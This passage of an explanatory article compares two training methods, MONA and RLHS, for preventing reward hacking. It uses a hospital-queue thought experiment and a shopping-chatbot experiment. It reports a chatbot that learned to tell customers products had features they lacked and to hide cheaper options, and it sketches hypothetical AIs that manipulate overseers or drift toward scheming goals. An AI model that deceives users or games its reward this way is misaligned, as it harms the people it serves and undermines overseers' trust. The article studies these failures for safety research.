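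The experiments with tests and loans used the second method, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be the best choice. The third is less safe because a better forecast can lead to worse approval decisions. Suppose traders in a prediction market realise that patients will give up and go home under the closure plan, and correctly bet that recorded waits will fall. If the board sees only the market price, it will approve the plan without learning why the traders expect shorter waits.

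Filan points out that partial foresight is the danger. A board won't approve the plan if it foresees no improvement, or if it foresees patients giving up. But if it correctly predicts shorter waits without seeing how the plan will achieve them, it will reward the behaviour it should prevent. Lindner thinks overseers will seldom predict the result that well while missing the cause, though he accepts that this can happen with prediction markets.

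The AI might also propose delegating the work to a company that is paid for every minute it takes off the average wait. The board can easily predict that recorded waits will fall, but it may have no idea how the company will reduce them. If the board approves the contract, it in effect rewards an outcome, as ordinary training does.

### The cost of giving up moves like AlphaGo's 37th

Farquhar and colleagues concede that a move like AlphaGo's 37th would be hard or impossible to learn with MONA, because people didn't foresee how good it would be. AlphaGo could safely learn such moves because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Where the reward is less reliable, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a mistake in the reward. The researchers are willing to give up the brilliant strategies to avoid the ones that exploit mistakes.

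An AI trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. Suppose a Go expert rates each move by their own chance of winning if they took over afterwards. Playing alone, the expert considers two moves and picks the one with a 55% chance. The AI can get a rating for every legal move and might find one the expert never considered, with a 60% chance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if these estimates are accurate and the AI always picks the best-rated move, it will do at least as well as the expert on average.

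Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that move 37 is the best example. Lee and the commentators didn't dismiss it once they saw it, so a top professional might have approved it even if a good amateur wouldn't. Other moves by Go programs make sense only after ten more moves. Filan suggests training a Go program with approval from a program that plays like a good amateur, and measuring how much better the trained program becomes than the amateur-level one. Lindner expects such a program could become much better than people, because people can judge moves they wouldn't have thought of.

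In their 2025 paper, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring rather than MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in them. Reward hacking is now common in leading models, so there is more reason to test MONA on them, though MONA would help only with reward hacks that take several steps.

### Ngo's objections to short-sighted training

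Richard Ngo, a co-author of the paper that described the simulated claw, argued against short-sighted training in 2020 because he thought it had no major benefit to justify the extra work for the overseer. If the hospital AI moves twelve nurses to another department, a board using ordinary training can wait and reward the AI when queues get shorter. Under MONA, the board has to work out beforehand whether the move will help.

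That is a real drawback, but somebody has to predict how slow plans will turn out anyway, since training can't wait ten years for a result. If the board leaves the prediction to the AI, the board has to trust that the AI is pursuing the right goal.

Ngo also showed that approval and ordinary reward are mathematically interchangeable. If $M(s,a)$ is the overseer's approval of action $a$ in situation $s$, developers can define an ordinary reward

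$$R = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and the last term is the approval of the best action available there. When training adds up the rewards for a series of best actions, each subtracted term cancels with the approval in the next reward. An AI with ordinary training on $R$ therefore learns to choose the action with the highest approval, just as it would with short-sighted training. So approval can't prevent any behaviour that a suitable reward couldn't also prevent.

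In practice, though, overseers make mistakes, and the consequences may depend on whether the mistake is in a reward or in the judgment of a single move. The camera agent's reward failed to penalise the second box, and that small mistake was enough to make a whole series of bad moves worthwhile. Misjudging a single move slightly will more often lead to one poor move, and the overseer would have to make several mistakes that fit together to approve an elaborate trick.

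Ngo's most serious objection is that overseers might approve harmful plans even when they foresee them. Filan describes one of Ngo's examples, in which an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will continue. If the imagined book is propaganda for AI, the overseer may still approve the paragraph, either because the propaganda is persuasive or because the book would sell. The AI then earns reward for starting a manipulative plan, before anyone has seen the finished book.

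Lindner agrees that an AI could earn the highest approval this way. But he thinks training is unlikely to lead there, because the AI would have to stumble on a first step that both earns approval and sets up the trick. Filan counters with a deliberately far-fetched story about an AI that makes chemicals, one of which leaves people slightly woozy and easy to please. An overseer who foresees being pleased may take this as a good sign and approve, so training gradually makes the chemicals stronger. Lindner has no argument that rules this out, and says the risk depends on how likely such a first step is.

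Short-sighted training may also produce an AI with long-term goals, since the overseer approves of steps that serve the long term. Developers train an AI in episodes, which are single stretches of activity that they reward. Carlsmith argues that training an AI to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to care about what happens after an episode ends, even if the episodes are short. Such goals could give it a reason to scheme. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't rule this out. MONA stops rewarding long-term cheating, but an AI could still cheat because of goals it acquired some other way.

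### Judging advice after seeing what happened

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues at Princeton (2025) propose nearly the opposite of MONA. They argue that people should judge an AI's advice after seeing where it leads. Letting people live through the consequences of bad advice would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a second AI simulates the consequences.

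The test used a chatbot that helps customers choose between three products. The chatbot can see every product's features and price, but the customer has to ask about the features. Each customer has one essential requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution.

The researchers scored the real benefit of each purchase. If two televisions with 8K cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. Buying a television without 8K scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0.

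A large language model played the customers and gave feedback by choosing which of two conversations it preferred. In one version of the training, it chose straight after the conversations. In the other, it first learned whether the product the customer had bought met the requirement. The table shows the results for one of the chatbots, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| How the researchers trained the chatbot | Customer satisfaction | Real benefit |
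|---|---|---|
| Feedback straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, but with the chatbot's own, weaker model as the simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose throughout training while the real benefit fell. Only a purchase that fails the customer's requirement has a negative score, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't have what they needed. The chatbot had learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked.

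Liang and colleagues also tested similar chatbots on 200 people. Right after the conversation, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. Once they knew whether they had bought the right thing, their ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers would return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

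The difference between the two kinds of feedback comes down to whose beliefs about the world decide the score. In simplified form,

$$V_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}\left[U(s,z)\right] \qquad V_{\text{after}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\left[U(s,z)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K, and $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $U$ is the benefit the customer can expect, given both. Before the outcome, the customer has to average $U$ using their own beliefs $b(z)$, which the chatbot has influenced. Afterwards, the average uses the simulator's beliefs $w$, which don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

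Suppose the chatbot has made a customer 95% sure that the cheapest television has 8K. The customer values the purchase at 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1, or 0.90. If a simulator puts the chance at only 10%, the same purchase scores −0.80, so the chatbot no longer gets a high reward for the lie.

Hindsight didn't make the chatbot fully honest. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, and hindsight would have shown that its racks were adjustable, as promised. The simulation didn't cover products the customer hadn't bought, so the chatbot could earn a good rating while hiding the cheaper one. A hospital board that simulates only the plan the AI recommends could similarly miss a better one.

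### Simulators that are wrong and overseers who are fooled

In their discussion of RLHS, Farquhar and colleagues regard the lying chatbot as a case of single-step reward hacking. They would rather deal with it by giving overseers better help in judging each answer. They worry that letting outcomes affect the reward will encourage tricks that take several steps.

The two experiments suggest that each method would work poorly on the other's problem. An overseer who judged the chatbot's answers before seeing any outcome could easily approve the lie about the television. In the programming task, an evaluator who waited until the program passed all ten tests might give the easy tests full marks. Neither paper tests this directly.

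Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. Its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says, so the chatbot has no incentive to cause them. Their results support this, since even the weaker simulator turned a large loss into a small gain. But an AI can benefit from a simulator's mistakes without causing them. If a hospital simulator always assumes that patients who leave the queue will see a family doctor, training will reward plans that drive patients away, even if the AI deceives no one.

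The shop was also unusually easy to simulate, because what mattered was whether a product had a particular feature. Simulating a hospital closure means predicting how patients, nurses and ambulance crews will respond to something they may never have experienced. If the simulator could do that reliably, RLHS could reward a plan that MONA would miss because the board would never have foreseen its benefits.

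The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers $N$ periods after the present one, the part it leaves out can be at most a share $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference between two plans. Suppose each month counts for 10% less than the one before, so that $\gamma$ is 0.9. A simulation that stops at month three could leave out up to 66% of that difference, and one that stops at month 24 could leave out up to about 7%. An evaluator who saw only the first three months of the closures would see waits going up and probably reject a sound plan.

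MONA depends more on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues assume that the first steps of a trick will usually look strange or pointless to the overseer, who will therefore rate them below honest steps. They also assume that the overseer can recognise a useful step without having thought of it. MONA will reward persuasion if overseers are easy to persuade, and it will produce an AI that rarely proposes anything with early harm if they are too cautious.

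A board might get some of the benefits of both by watching a simulation of the plan before deciding whether to approve it. Lindner makes a related point about the chemicals in Filan's story, which is that someone who watched a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving of it would be more suspicious than someone who had already taken it. The board would need to see how the plan achieved its results. Members could object if the simulation showed patients leaving the queue without seeing a doctor, but they would probably approve if they saw only the average wait.
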